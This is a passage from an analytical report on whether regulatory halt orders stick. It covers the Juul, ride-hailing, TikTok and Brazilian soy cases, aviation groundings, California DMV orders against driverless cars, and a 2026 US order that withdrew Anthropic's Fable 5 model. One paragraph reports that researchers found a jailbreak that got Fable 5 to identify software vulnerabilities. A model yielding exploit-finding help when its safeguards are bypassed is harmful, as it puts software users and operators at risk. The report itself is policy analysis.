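These values are too high for an average halt, because both markets are well known partly because their halts went badly. Many firms can make vapes and compounded injections cheaply, and customers want them enough to pay out of pocket. When Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys, no other company could supply the gene therapy, so *w* was practically zero.

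## How a banned product becomes legal afterwards

A workaround lets use continue while the order stands, but sometimes the order itself ends. The chance that it is still in force at a given date is *q*, for which this report has so far used an invented value of 0.7 after one year. Most banned products that later became legal did so in one of four ways. A court may suspend the order long enough for the regulator to approve the product. The regulator may write a new legal category that fits it. The government may hold off enforcing a valid ban until the owner agrees to a deal. Or so many people may already be using the product that the government would rather legalize it than punish them.

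### Juul: a stay, then approval

On 23 June 2022 the FDA ordered Juul to take all its vapes off the US market. According to FDA (2024), the agency had concluded that Juul's applications contained too little evidence about toxicity, and that some of the data on genetic damage and on chemicals leaching from the cartridges were insufficient or conflicting. It had not concluded that the products were unusually dangerous. Juul asked the agency to suspend the order and the agency refused. The next day a federal appeals court granted a temporary stay.

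Eleven days later, on 5 July, the FDA itself suspended the order but did not rescind it, citing scientific issues specific to Juul's application that needed more review. Morris (2022) reported in *Juul e-cigs are already back on shelves* that Juul's court filing had accused the agency of overlooking more than 6,000 pages of data and giving in to political pressure. No court had ruled on those accusations when the FDA suspended the order.

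In June 2024 the agency rescinded the order, partly because of later court rulings on other makers' denials and partly because of information from Juul. This put the applications back under review but did not make the products legal. For the next 13 months Juul's vapes were unauthorized but tolerated, as they had been before the order. They had been sold that way since 2015, according to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025).

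On 17 July 2025 the FDA authorized the Juul device and four tobacco and menthol cartridges. It credited new information that Juul had submitted after a letter listing the gaps in its application, and a two-year study in which many smokers switched completely to the product. The authorization came 1,120 days after the order, which had bound Juul for only about one day. Sales continued throughout, according to Bloomberg Law's *Juul Gets FDA Authorization to Sell E-Cigarettes, Cartridges* (2025).

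Juul did not win by holding out. Its share of the US market had fallen from more than 75% to nearly half by the autumn of 2021, well before the order. Since the order, it has laid off hundreds of employees and paid about $3 billion to settle lawsuits over teenage use (Perrone 2026, *Juul gets OK to sell updated vaping device with age-gating technology*). In 2019 it stopped selling the fruit and candy flavours that made up most of its sales, so the FDA approved a narrower range than the one that made the company famous.

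Some critics think even this range should have stayed illegal. In a letter published by Senator Durbin's office (2025), lawmakers blamed Juul for addicting millions of children and objected to the menthol cartridges in particular. Juul was still among the five most-used brands among students who vape, although youth vaping had fallen to its lowest level in over a decade.

### Ride-hailing: a new legal category

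Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010. That October, the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses limousines and other hired cars, told it to stop operating without a licence, but Uber kept operating. The Commission later sent cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations to Uber and two newer rivals, Lyft and SideCar, for operating without authority.

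In December 2012 the Commission began writing rules for these services, and in January 2013 it agreed to suspend Uber's notice and citation until the rules were ready, according to The Next Web's *Uber enters an operating agreement with California regulators* (2013). Lyft got a similar agreement. Both companies therefore had permission to operate about eight months before the rules existed.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) sets out the legal argument. Uber contended that it was not a "charter-party carrier", the category for limousines, and SideCar called itself a technology platform. The highway patrol and the taxi companies thought existing law plainly covered both. One taxi firm, Luxor Cab, argued that a new way of summoning a car does not change the nature of the business. The Commission decided that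 Uber and SideCar were carrying passengers for money and that it could regulate them. But it found that they did not fit neatly into the rules for taxis or limousines, so it created a new category, the transportation network company.

The companies lost the legal argument but were allowed to operate, provided that each had a permit, insurance, criminal background checks on drivers, a training programme and a zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol. The first licence went to a smaller company, Summon, in March 2014, after it showed that it met all 28 rules, according to Auto Rental News' *CPUC Issues First License for Ride-Share Company* (2014).

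The interim agreement also protected Uber from other authorities. When the Los Angeles transport department sent the three companies cease-and-desist letters in June 2013, Uber's spokesman answered that the state had already authorized it to operate throughout California (Auto Rental News, 2013).

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses its title phrase for businesses in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. It describes three tactics: starting in a legal grey area or breaking the law, growing "too big to ban" before regulators can react, and turning customers into a political force. In some cities, Uber cut fares so low that it was paying part of the cost of each ride, which makes more sense as a way to gain support among voters than as a way to earn money that year.

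This can happen quickly, as it did in Virginia. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop all operations. Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of the official responsible, and within days hundreds of them had emailed him. It also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers, and several weeks later the state granted a temporary permit that Uber's lobbyists had proposed.

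Barry and Pollman argue that the strategy suits companies that can add customers cheaply, talk to them directly through an app, and attract both well-off people and people on modest incomes. Its success also depends on the penalty, since the threat of prison for executives deters far more than a fine on the company. That threat seems to have deterred Kalshi in Utah. Uber's experience in France fits this too. It kept its UberPop service running after a new law made it illegal, and paid its drivers' fines, but suspended the service in July 2015, a few days after the police detained two of its managers.

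The hope of becoming legal also changes an addressee's first decision. The hypothetical firm that expected to lose $25 million by continuing obeyed when it stood to earn only $6 million in the 60 days before the authority could force it to stop. Now suppose that a legal market would be worth $200 million to the firm, and that staying open for those 60 days raises its chance of getting one by ten percentage points. That adds $20 million to the expected gain, for a total of $26 million, which exceeds the $25 million loss, so the firm stays open.

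In this example, defying the order raises the chance of legalization by ten points. The increase from defiance may be much smaller than the total chance of legalization. If the authority is 30% likely to legalize the product whether or not the firm stops, staying open does not raise that chance.

Most of Barry and Pollman's examples are companies that succeeded, though they mention some that failed. Aereo, which sent broadcast television over the internet, and the music-sharing service Napster both went bankrupt after losing in court. A group in Ohio spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot initiative that would have legalized marijuana and given its backers the sole right to grow it for recreational use. Many other companies probably shut down after the first letter ordering them to stop and were never written about.

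### TikTok: non-enforcement, then a deal

The 2024 law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. It threatened companies that distributed or hosted the app with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion, too much for any app store to treat as a cost of doing business. In the earlier inequality, the penalty *F* was practically unlimited, so compliance depended on *p*, the chance of having to pay it.

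Mobilizing users had not worked for TikTok. In March 2024 the app urged its users to phone Congress, and they flooded congressional offices with calls. The House committee handling the bill approved it 50 to 0 the same day. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to its successor. TikTok wanted firmer assurances for its suppliers, and on the evening of 18 January it shut down its app for American users. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The next morning Donald Trump, who would take office the following day, promised to delay the ban and protect the suppliers from liability. Service resumed about half a day after the shutdown.

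Oracle and the other hosting companies trusted the promise and restored service at once. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, when they had the Justice Department's written assurance that it would not penalize them. Money may explain the difference, since TikTok was one of Oracle's big customers but only one of millions of apps in the stores. During the 26 days TikTok was missing from the stores, people who already had it could use it but new users could not download it, so the ban stopped the app's growth though it barely reduced its use.

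The law allowed the president one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump postponed enforcement five times between January and September 2025. The last order set a deadline of 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, and the deal closed the day before. By then the ban had been law for 368 days, and the app had been offline for about half a day.

The final deal gives Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX 15% each of a new American joint venture. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold nearly a third. ByteDance itself keeps 19.9% (Schulze, 2026, *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US*). The deal keeps ByteDance's stake below 20% because the 2024 law treats an app as foreign-controlled if owners from an adversary country hold 20% or more.

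It is doubtful that this amounts to the sale Congress demanded. The venture controls data protection, content moderation and the security of the algorithm that chooses what people see, and Oracle audits it. But the venture licenses that algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), and the 2024 law forbids cooperation with the old owner on the recommendation algorithm. TikTok's global business also kept e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

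The deal valued the American business at about $14 billion, roughly what analysts think it earns in advertising in a single year. ByteDance seems to have sold at a steep discount because it missed the deadline, but the valuation could also be low because ByteDance kept some of the commercial side. The published terms don't show how much each factor lowered the valuation.

The government now treats the matter as closed. In July 2026 its lawyers decided that federal employees could have TikTok on official devices again. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked this interpretation for making the word "owned" meaningless. In August the White House ended the ban on government devices, saying the new ownership had removed the security threat, according to PYMNTS's *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership* (2026).

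### Brazilian soy: facts on the ground

In Brazil, farmers made the decisions, rather than a company as in the other three cases. In 1998 the country's biosafety commission cleared a soybean that the American company Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. A consumer group, Idec, went to court, and the judges blocked commercial planting until an environmental impact study was completed. The soybean was not yet in use, so this was not strictly a halt order.

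Argentina already grew genetically modified soy. Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the Brazilian state on the Argentine border, brought seed across illegally and then saved part of each harvest to plant the next. By 2003, by most estimates, modified soy made up most of the state's crop. The government could have barred the sale of that harvest, but this would have ruined many farmers.

On 26 March 2003 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, whose party had opposed modified crops, signed Provisional Measure 113, a decree that took effect immediately but needed Congress's approval later. It let farmers sell the 2003 harvest until the end of January 2004 but forbade them to use any of it as seed. Six months later, Provisional Measure 131 let farmers plant seed they had saved from that harvest. The government made another exception for the next season, and in March 2005 a general biosafety law legalized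 the crop permanently.

Each of the early measures covered only a single harvest or season, but farmers could see that the government would find it hard to prosecute this year's planting after excusing last year's. Monsanto, which had not been able to sell its seed legally in Brazil, began to collect a fee when growers delivered their harvest, so it profited from the farmers' breach without needing to break the ban itself.

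### Whether defiance paid

The most obvious reading of these cases is that defiance is rewarded, but they can also be read as mistaken orders that legalization corrected. Both readings can be true of the same case, since an order may be wrong and the authority may still have corrected it only because people ignored it.

| Case | Order or ban | Permission | How long supply stopped | What had changed by then |
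|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juul | June 2022 | July 2025 | A day at most | New data, a longer review, court rulings on other makers |
| Ride-hailing in California | October 2010 | Interim in January 2013, rules in September 2013 | Not at all | Insurance, background checks, driver training |
| TikTok in the US | January 2025 | January 2026 | About half a day (26 days for downloads) | Majority ownership, control of data |
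| Modified soy in Brazil | 1998 | One season at a time from 2003, permanent in 2005 | Planting spread during the ban | Nothing about the crop |

One way to tell the readings apart is to ask whether the authority learned anything about the product between the order and the permission. The FDA did, because its order had rested on missing evidence, and it then got new studies from Juul and spent three years on the review. Virginia's officials can't have learned much about the safety of Uber's drivers in 48 hours, but they had learned how many people would complain. California's Commission held workshops and took evidence from taxi companies, disability groups and the police, so its 2013 rules were a considered response, though the interim agreements came before most of that work.

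The treatment of people who obeyed is even better evidence, and Brazil's second measure is the clearest example. It allowed farmers to plant only seed they had kept from the 2003 harvest, and the only farmers with such seed had grown the illegal crop or got the seed from someone who had. Farmers who had followed the court's ruling got nothing. If the government had simply concluded that the soy was safe, it would have had no reason to limit the permission to those who had broken the rule.

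Companies that had waited could also get licences under the ride-hailing rules. Summon got the first licence, and the Commission did not list it among the three companies that had received citations. But a newcomer licensed in March 2014 had to compete with Uber and Lyft, which had already had years to sign up drivers and riders.

Some companies also stopped selling a product first and brought it back later. If this is common, defiance is not necessary. Biogen and Elan suspended sales of the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri in February 2005 after patients developed a rare brain infection, and the FDA let it return with restrictions in June 2006. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, in 2000 and got it back on the market in 2002, also with restrictions. Sarepta waited about a week, and Anthropic had its models back less than three weeks after obeying the June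 2026 directive. Each company had a product that nobody else could supply in the same form, and patients or customers who wanted it. These cases are not a fair sample either, but they show that a company can obey an order and still get it reversed.

It is hard to separate the effects of popularity and defiance on whether a ban is lifted. Patients lobbied for Tysabri's return while it was off the market, so a company can mobilize its customers even after obeying. Customers angry at losing a product may be more persuasive than contented ones who still have it. A firm that stops loses its growth, which matters most for a young company that is not yet too big to ban. Uber would probably have vanished if it had obeyed in 2010, whereas Juul might well have survived a year off the shelves in 2022.

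Barry and Pollman are divided on whether this is good for the public. Some laws protect a small group that lobbies hard for them, at the expense of everyone else, most of whom hardly notice. Taxi licensing is a plausible example. A company that makes it easy for customers to object can help get rid of such laws. But it will use the same power against good laws, since it pursues its own profit. Its customers also speak only for themselves, and people harmed by the product may not have an app they can use to complain.

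Juul's case looks mostly like a correction, made through the courts. In California and Brazil, defiance very likely caused the legalization, though the rule may have been a poor one in both places. Brazil's own biosafety commission had cleared the soy five years before the government gave in. Neither explanation fits TikTok well. ByteDance refused to sell by the deadline, but the government itself set the law aside, for political reasons that would have been hard to predict a year earlier.

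### How often orders last

These four cases are a very poor basis for estimating *q* because we chose cases in which the order failed. Orders that worked, such as a cease-and-desist letter that closed a small company, rarely get written about.

FDA's *Tobacco Products Marketing Orders* lists every decision on a vape maker's application that the agency chose to announce by name. Between October 2021 and August 2025, 21 of these announcements included a denial, and only one of the 21, Juul's, ended with the FDA authorizing the same products. Being a large company was not enough to get a denial reversed. Reynolds, whose Vuse brand now outsells Juul, accounts for five of the 21, and none of its refused products appears among the later authorizations.

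That gives a reversal rate of about 5%, but *q* is lower than 95%, because an order under a stay is not in force either. The list does not record stays, such as the one an appeals court granted in 2023 on a denial of Reynolds's menthol vapes. If five of the 21 denials were under a stay a year later, *q* would be 0.76. The orders look weaker still when counted by product, because a single ruling in August 2026 overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products.

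For popular consumer products, the cases described so far provide some evidence about *q*, as long as we correct for how they were selected. In four of eight cases, the order had lapsed or was not being applied a year later: Juul, TikTok, and ride-hailing in California and Virginia. In the other four, the order was still in force, regardless of how well people complied: the ban on Brazilian soy, the extension of US tobacco law to synthetic nicotine, and the deadlines for compounded semaglutide and tirzepatide. Kalshi is not counted because its cases are still in the courts. Before any correction for selection, these cases give a *q* of 0.5.

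Now suppose that a reversed order is *k* times as likely as a surviving one to become well known. If the true share of orders reversed within a year is *r*, the share among well-known orders is

*k × r / (k × r + 1 − r)*

Setting this equal to one half gives *r* = 1/(*k* + 1). If reversals are twice as likely to become known (*k* = 2), a third of orders are really reversed and *q* is 0.67. If they are five times as likely (*k* = 5), *q* is 0.83. Nobody has measured *k*. A value of two seems low for orders in general, but all eight of these orders involved widely used products, and orders against such products tend to make the news whether or not they are reversed.

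So a reasonable estimate of *q* after one year is about two thirds for a popular product whose supplier has money and loyal customers, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.85. For an ordinary order against an ordinary product, *q* is probably 0.9 or more. Both figures fall with time. For example, Brazil's ban on modified soy would count as surviving after one year, but it was gone after seven.

In the invented case of 1,000 machines, with *s* at 0.9, *c* at 0.66 and *w* at 0.2, the order stops 48% of use while it is in force. With *q* at 0.67, the expected share of use stopped after a year is 32%, or 20% if workarounds bring back half of the stopped use instead of a fifth.

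Even this may be too optimistic, because *q* is based on the number of orders, while the stopped share is based on the amount of use. Suppose nine orders cover a million users each and a tenth order covers 100 million. If only the tenth order fails, 90% of the orders survive, but they cover about 8% of the users.

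## Halts that are followed almost completely

When a regulator grounds a type of aircraft, airlines usually stop flying it within hours and don't start again until the regulator lets them, whereas Juul, Uber and TikTok all outlasted orders to stop. California's regulator of driverless cars has had similar success with its last two big orders, after a worse start in 2016. These cases are close to the most that a halt order can achieve.

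### The Boeing 737 MAX

An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. A Lion Air MAX had crashed off Indonesia the previous October. On Monday China told its airlines to stop flying the plane, and the European Union's regulator followed on Tuesday. On Wednesday Canada joined some 40 countries that had already barred it, according to Miller and Gillies (2019).

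The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was among the last to ground the 737 Max. On Tuesday it still saw "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding, but on Wednesday afternoon it ordered one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019), the agency's acting head attributed the reversal to better satellite data, which showed that the Ethiopian plane's track was very close to Lion Air's. AIN (2019) reported that lawmakers and President Trump had also been pressing for a grounding, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

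The FAA's emergency order took effect immediately. A MAX already in the air could fly on to its next planned landing but could not take off again. The last one carrying passengers, a Southwest Airlines flight from Oakland, landed in Newark at about 7 that evening, according to Fortune (2019). Some flights without passengers continued, because the order allowed special permits for purposes such as taking a plane to storage or testing a newly built one. The FAA had to approve these flights in advance, whereas each doctor decided alone whether to prescribe cisapride.

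The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX stood for about 20 months. When the FAA rescinded it in November 2020, a narrower directive replaced it, requiring corrective action on each existing plane before it could fly again. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020). In the earlier formula, *s* and *c* were practically 1 for American passenger flights, and *w* was 0. The order was still in force a year after it was issued, so the stopped share at that date was about 100%.

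Compliance was easier because the order applied directly to the airlines using the MAX, and only three US airlines flew it. In a car recall, by contrast, the maker has a legal duty but the driver does not. The order also covered every MAX in US territory, so foreign airlines could not fill the gap with their own MAX jets.

The MAX grounding is a weak test of whether airlines obey an order they dislike, though. By the time the FAA acted, Boeing itself was recommending a worldwide suspension, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*. Obeying also cost the airlines little at first. The plane made 40 of United's 4,800 daily flights and 85 of American's 6,700, and United expected to swap in other aircraft or rebook customers. In the earlier inequality, *π* was small, *T* was close to zero, and *G* was very large because an airline can't fly without the FAA's permission.

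### Routine directives and the 2008 audit

The FAA rarely grounds a whole fleet. It much more often issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair a type of aircraft by a deadline. A plane that misses the deadline may not fly, so each directive is a conditional halt order for every plane it covers.

In 2008 the FAA fined Southwest $10.2 million for missing required inspections and then continuing to carry passengers on the planes after noticing the mistake. Southwest planned to appeal. It grounded 38 aircraft to inspect them again and repaired cracks in the fuselages of four, according to the safety magazine ISHN.

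The FAA could have caught this much earlier. Its inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999, according to *Safety Challenges*, a statement by the Transportation Department's inspector general. When Southwest disclosed the problem, the FAA had not completed 21 key inspections of the airline for at least five years. Some inspectors had tried to act, but James Oberstar, who chaired the House transportation committee, said there was compelling evidence that an FAA supervisor had repeatedly vetoed strong enforcement (AIN, 2008). Southwest insisted that it had always complied fully with another directive Congress had raised, on rudders.

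The scandal led the FAA to check every US airline. It first checked at least ten directives at each one and announced 99% compliance, though four carriers were still under investigation, according to Defense Daily. The agency's safety chief called Southwest an aberration. The full audit of more than 5,600 checks found 98% compliance. In the other 2%, or a little over 110 checks, the airlines fixed the problem before the planes flew again, according to the FAA's announcement on AviationPros.

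These figures are very high, but the airlines knew inspectors were coming and had time to fix problems. The first round also took place at the airlines' headquarters, where inspectors can read maintenance records but can't see whether a mechanic did the job properly.

The percentage is also based on checks, and one failed check can involve hundreds of planes. Airlines grounded nearly 700 aircraft and cancelled 4,198 flights after the checks began, according to the *IG Statement on Safety and Modernization*. Many of those flights belonged to American, which grounded its MD-80 jets over a wiring directive. Suppose inspectors make 100 checks, each of one directive at one airline, and 98 pass. If one failure is a repair that an airline did wrongly on all 300 of its planes of one type, the compliance rate is 98% but at least 300 planes don't comply.

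The share of planes that comply with every directive can also be much lower than the compliance rate for a single directive. If 50 directives apply to each plane and airlines follow each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 36% of planes comply with all 50. Failures probably cluster in badly run fleets, so the real share would be higher.

A rise in FAA approvals for alternative ways of meeting directives suggests that small deviations had been common. An airline that wants to meet a directive in a different way can ask the FAA to approve its method. American received 47 of these approvals in the year from April 2008, up from seven the year before, and Southwest received 68, up from 16, according to AviationPros' *A year after groundings, FAA tougher on American Airlines*. Previously, an airline and its local FAA office might have agreed informally that a deviation was too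 small to need approval. Some of the failures in 2008 may also have been honest misreadings, since the FAA promised after the audit to write clearer directives. The FAA also set up a team to examine the wiring directive and how it develops directives in general, and the team published FAA's *Airworthiness Directive Process Review* (2009).

Ninety-eight percent is a reasonable estimate of how often airlines follow a routine directive when the FAA is about to check, but there is no good estimate for the years when it wasn't checking.

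### One regulator and three driverless car companies

California's DMV has halted driverless cars from several companies, including Uber in 2016, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026. Comparing these three holds the regulator constant, although its rules changed over those ten years.

| Company | How fast the DMV acted | What it stopped | When the company stopped | Did it stop more than that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
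| Uber, 2016 | Letter on 14 December, registrations revoked a week later | 16 test cars | On the day of the revocation | No, it moved the cars to Arizona |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days after an accident | All driverless cars in California | The same day | Yes, driverless cars nationwide within days, and later all its driving |
| Waymo, 2026 | Six days after the first of two incidents | Driverless cars on California freeways | At once, as far as is known | Yes, freeways in other states |

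Uber started its self-driving service in San Francisco without the DMV's permit for testing autonomous cars. The DMV sent a letter telling it to stop, and Uber refused, as it had with its ride-hailing service six years earlier. According to the local broadcaster KQED, Uber argued that its cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous because they needed a person in the driver's seat. The argument was not absurd. Uber compared its technology to the driver assistance in cars already on sale (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

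The DMV then revoked the cars' registrations, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars were not marked as test vehicles, according to Thanawala (2016), in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*. No car may use public roads without a registration, so the definition of "autonomous" no longer mattered, and Uber took the cars off the roads the same day.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, needed much less persuasion. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, the California DMV asked it to halve its active fleet. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. The DMV had only made a request, but it could suspend Cruise's permits.

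The DMV suspended Cruise's permits two months later. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that the video Cruise showed it the next day ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. In a law firm's report published by Cruise (2024), many Cruise employees said that they had played the full video, though poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing all of it. The firm could not determine which video the DMV saw, but it found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials, and that nobody pointed it out to the officials.

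The order of 24 October left Cruise little room for delay, because police could impound any car it operated under a suspended permit and asking for a hearing would not suspend the order. Juul, by contrast, had a court's stay within a day. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no set end date but did not affect the company's permit for testing with a safety driver.

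Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city, saying it needed to rebuild public trust (Fortune, 2023). At first its supervised cars kept driving, even in California (Carrier Management, 2023). Later it paused supervised and manual driving as well (IoT M2M Council, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

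The 2026 restriction on Waymo was narrower because the DMV had new powers. Under rules adopted that April, it can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026). It can now order the kind of cut it had to request from Cruise. The rules also let local emergency officials declare a temporary no-go zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes.

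On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101. The next day a driver filmed another trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, its spokesman said (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). It has now barred Waymo from California freeways until the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

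Waymo's decision to leave freeways in other states is less surprising given what it had done that spring. In May it paused freeway rides in four cities to update its software (Tolomia (2026)) and resumed them in late July. In June it recalled thousands of robotaxis for a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). A fault in shared software is likely to affect every city, so it would be odd to fix it only in California. Waymo and Cruise also need the goodwill of other states and the federal regulator.

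Potter reported that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November but did not become public until the 17th, so for those six days other drivers had no reason to report a driverless Waymo on a freeway.

The DMV may have become better at getting companies to comply, but the companies also had different amounts to lose. Uber had 16 test cars and no permit, and it could move to other states. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, many of them in California, and the restriction only kept it off the freeways. The accident that led to Cruise's suspension was also far more serious than anything Uber's cars had done in their week on the road.

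### Conditions for high compliance

These cases suggest five conditions that make a halt easier to carry out:

1. There are few addressees.
2. The authority can pull a licence at once.
3. People outside the company can see whether use continues.
4. Customers don't want the product either.
5. Substitutes are at hand.

The MAX grounding met the first three conditions and the last, and probably the fourth, since many passengers were afraid to board the plane. A successful halt that met all five can't show which ones mattered, so for each condition the table gives a halt that lacked it. Comparing so few cases can't measure how much each condition adds.

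| Missing condition | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Few addressees | Mesh pause in England, sent to hospitals across the country | Tape operations fell by about 99% against the trend |
| A licence that can be pulled at once | Makena, whose maker had a right to a hearing | Sales continued for two and a half years |
| Visible use | Southwest's missed inspections | The planes kept carrying passengers |
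| Customers who refuse the product | Waymo's freeway rides | Waymo stopped them, including outside California |
| Substitutes | The 2008 groundings, when planes were nearly 80% full | Airlines grounded nearly 700 aircraft anyway |

The halt failed or stalled in the two cases that had neither a quick licence nor visible use, and it worked in the other three. The Southwest case is the most informative because so much else was the same as for the MAX, including the airline, the regulator and the regulator's power to ground planes. Anyone could follow the last MAX flight on a tracking website, but outside Southwest only the FAA could have found out whether a mechanic had checked a fuselage for cracks, and for years it didn't look.

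Being easy to see does little to stop a violation without a quick penalty, though. Uber's cars drove on San Francisco's public streets for a week after the DMV's letter, and Kalshi's Nevada contracts were on a public website for more than a year.

Support for the first condition depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The American vape market had many addressees, and its halts largely failed. English hospitals were also numerous, but they belonged to one health service that could instruct them all and hold a named director responsible. Having few addressees isn't enough, since Nevada had only Kalshi to deal with. Whether one authority controls all the addressees probably matters more than how many there are.

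Customer demand undermines a halt most when customers can get the product from somebody else. Waymo's riders presumably still wanted the faster route, but they couldn't send one of its cars onto the freeway themselves. Patients who wanted cheap semaglutide had hundreds of other sellers.

The availability of substitutes may affect how long a halt lasts more than whether companies obey it. Airlines could replace the MAX with other planes, and it stayed grounded for 20 months. Shipments of Elevidys, which had no equivalent, resumed for most patients after about a week. But the difference may have little to do with substitutes, because Boeing had a real fault to fix, while investigators had concluded by the time shipments resumed that the boy's death in Brazil was unrelated to the drug.

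## Orders to AI companies to withdraw a service

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers, or on a cloud company's, and customers reach it over a network. A provider that decides to obey a halt order can therefore end nearly all use within hours, without having to track down delivered units or write to their owners. Anthropic did this in June 2026. Halts have worked much less well when the provider had little presence in the country that ordered them.

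### The afternoon of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

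That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this on a call with White House officials on 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

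The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model and failed. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that this call came at 1 pm Eastern time.

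Both versions include a halt request that Anthropic did not carry out. The formal order, which Anthropic says it received at 5:21 pm, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Willison (2026), a software blogger, recorded the time of the shutdown independently of both sides, using a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Fable 5 answered at 9:57 pm and returned an error at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

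In the earlier inequality, *F* was zero for the request and included prison for the order. But some weeks earlier, the company had quickly complied when the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications company's access to Mythos, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan. Cutting off one customer costs far less than withdrawing a flagship product three days after launch.

Other companies that offered the models lost them too, though the letter did not name those companies. Amazon's cloud service revoked both models for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to a notice reproduced by IsDown (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. At GitLab, a rival coding platform, users who chose Fable 5 got errors until engineers removed it from the product, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). GitLab's customers therefore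 could not use the model even before GitLab acted, whereas a device recall depends on every hospital reading the recall notice.

It was a fairly easy test, though. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, although Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Customers could also switch immediately to the company's older models, which the order did not cover.

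### What the letter forbade

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included "deemed exports", in which a foreigner is given controlled technology inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not tell Anthropic to turn anything off, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

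Anthropic cut off the American in Ohio as well because, it said, the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. We have only the company's word for this, but it is very plausible. A provider can usually guess a user's country from the network address, but not the user's nationality. Suppose a service has a million users in the United States, 100,000 of them foreign nationals, and it asks everyone to declare their nationality. If 5% of the foreigners lie, the company has made 5,000 unlicensed exports. The letter threatens prosecution and sets no acceptable error rate. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have checked documents and kept its American customers.

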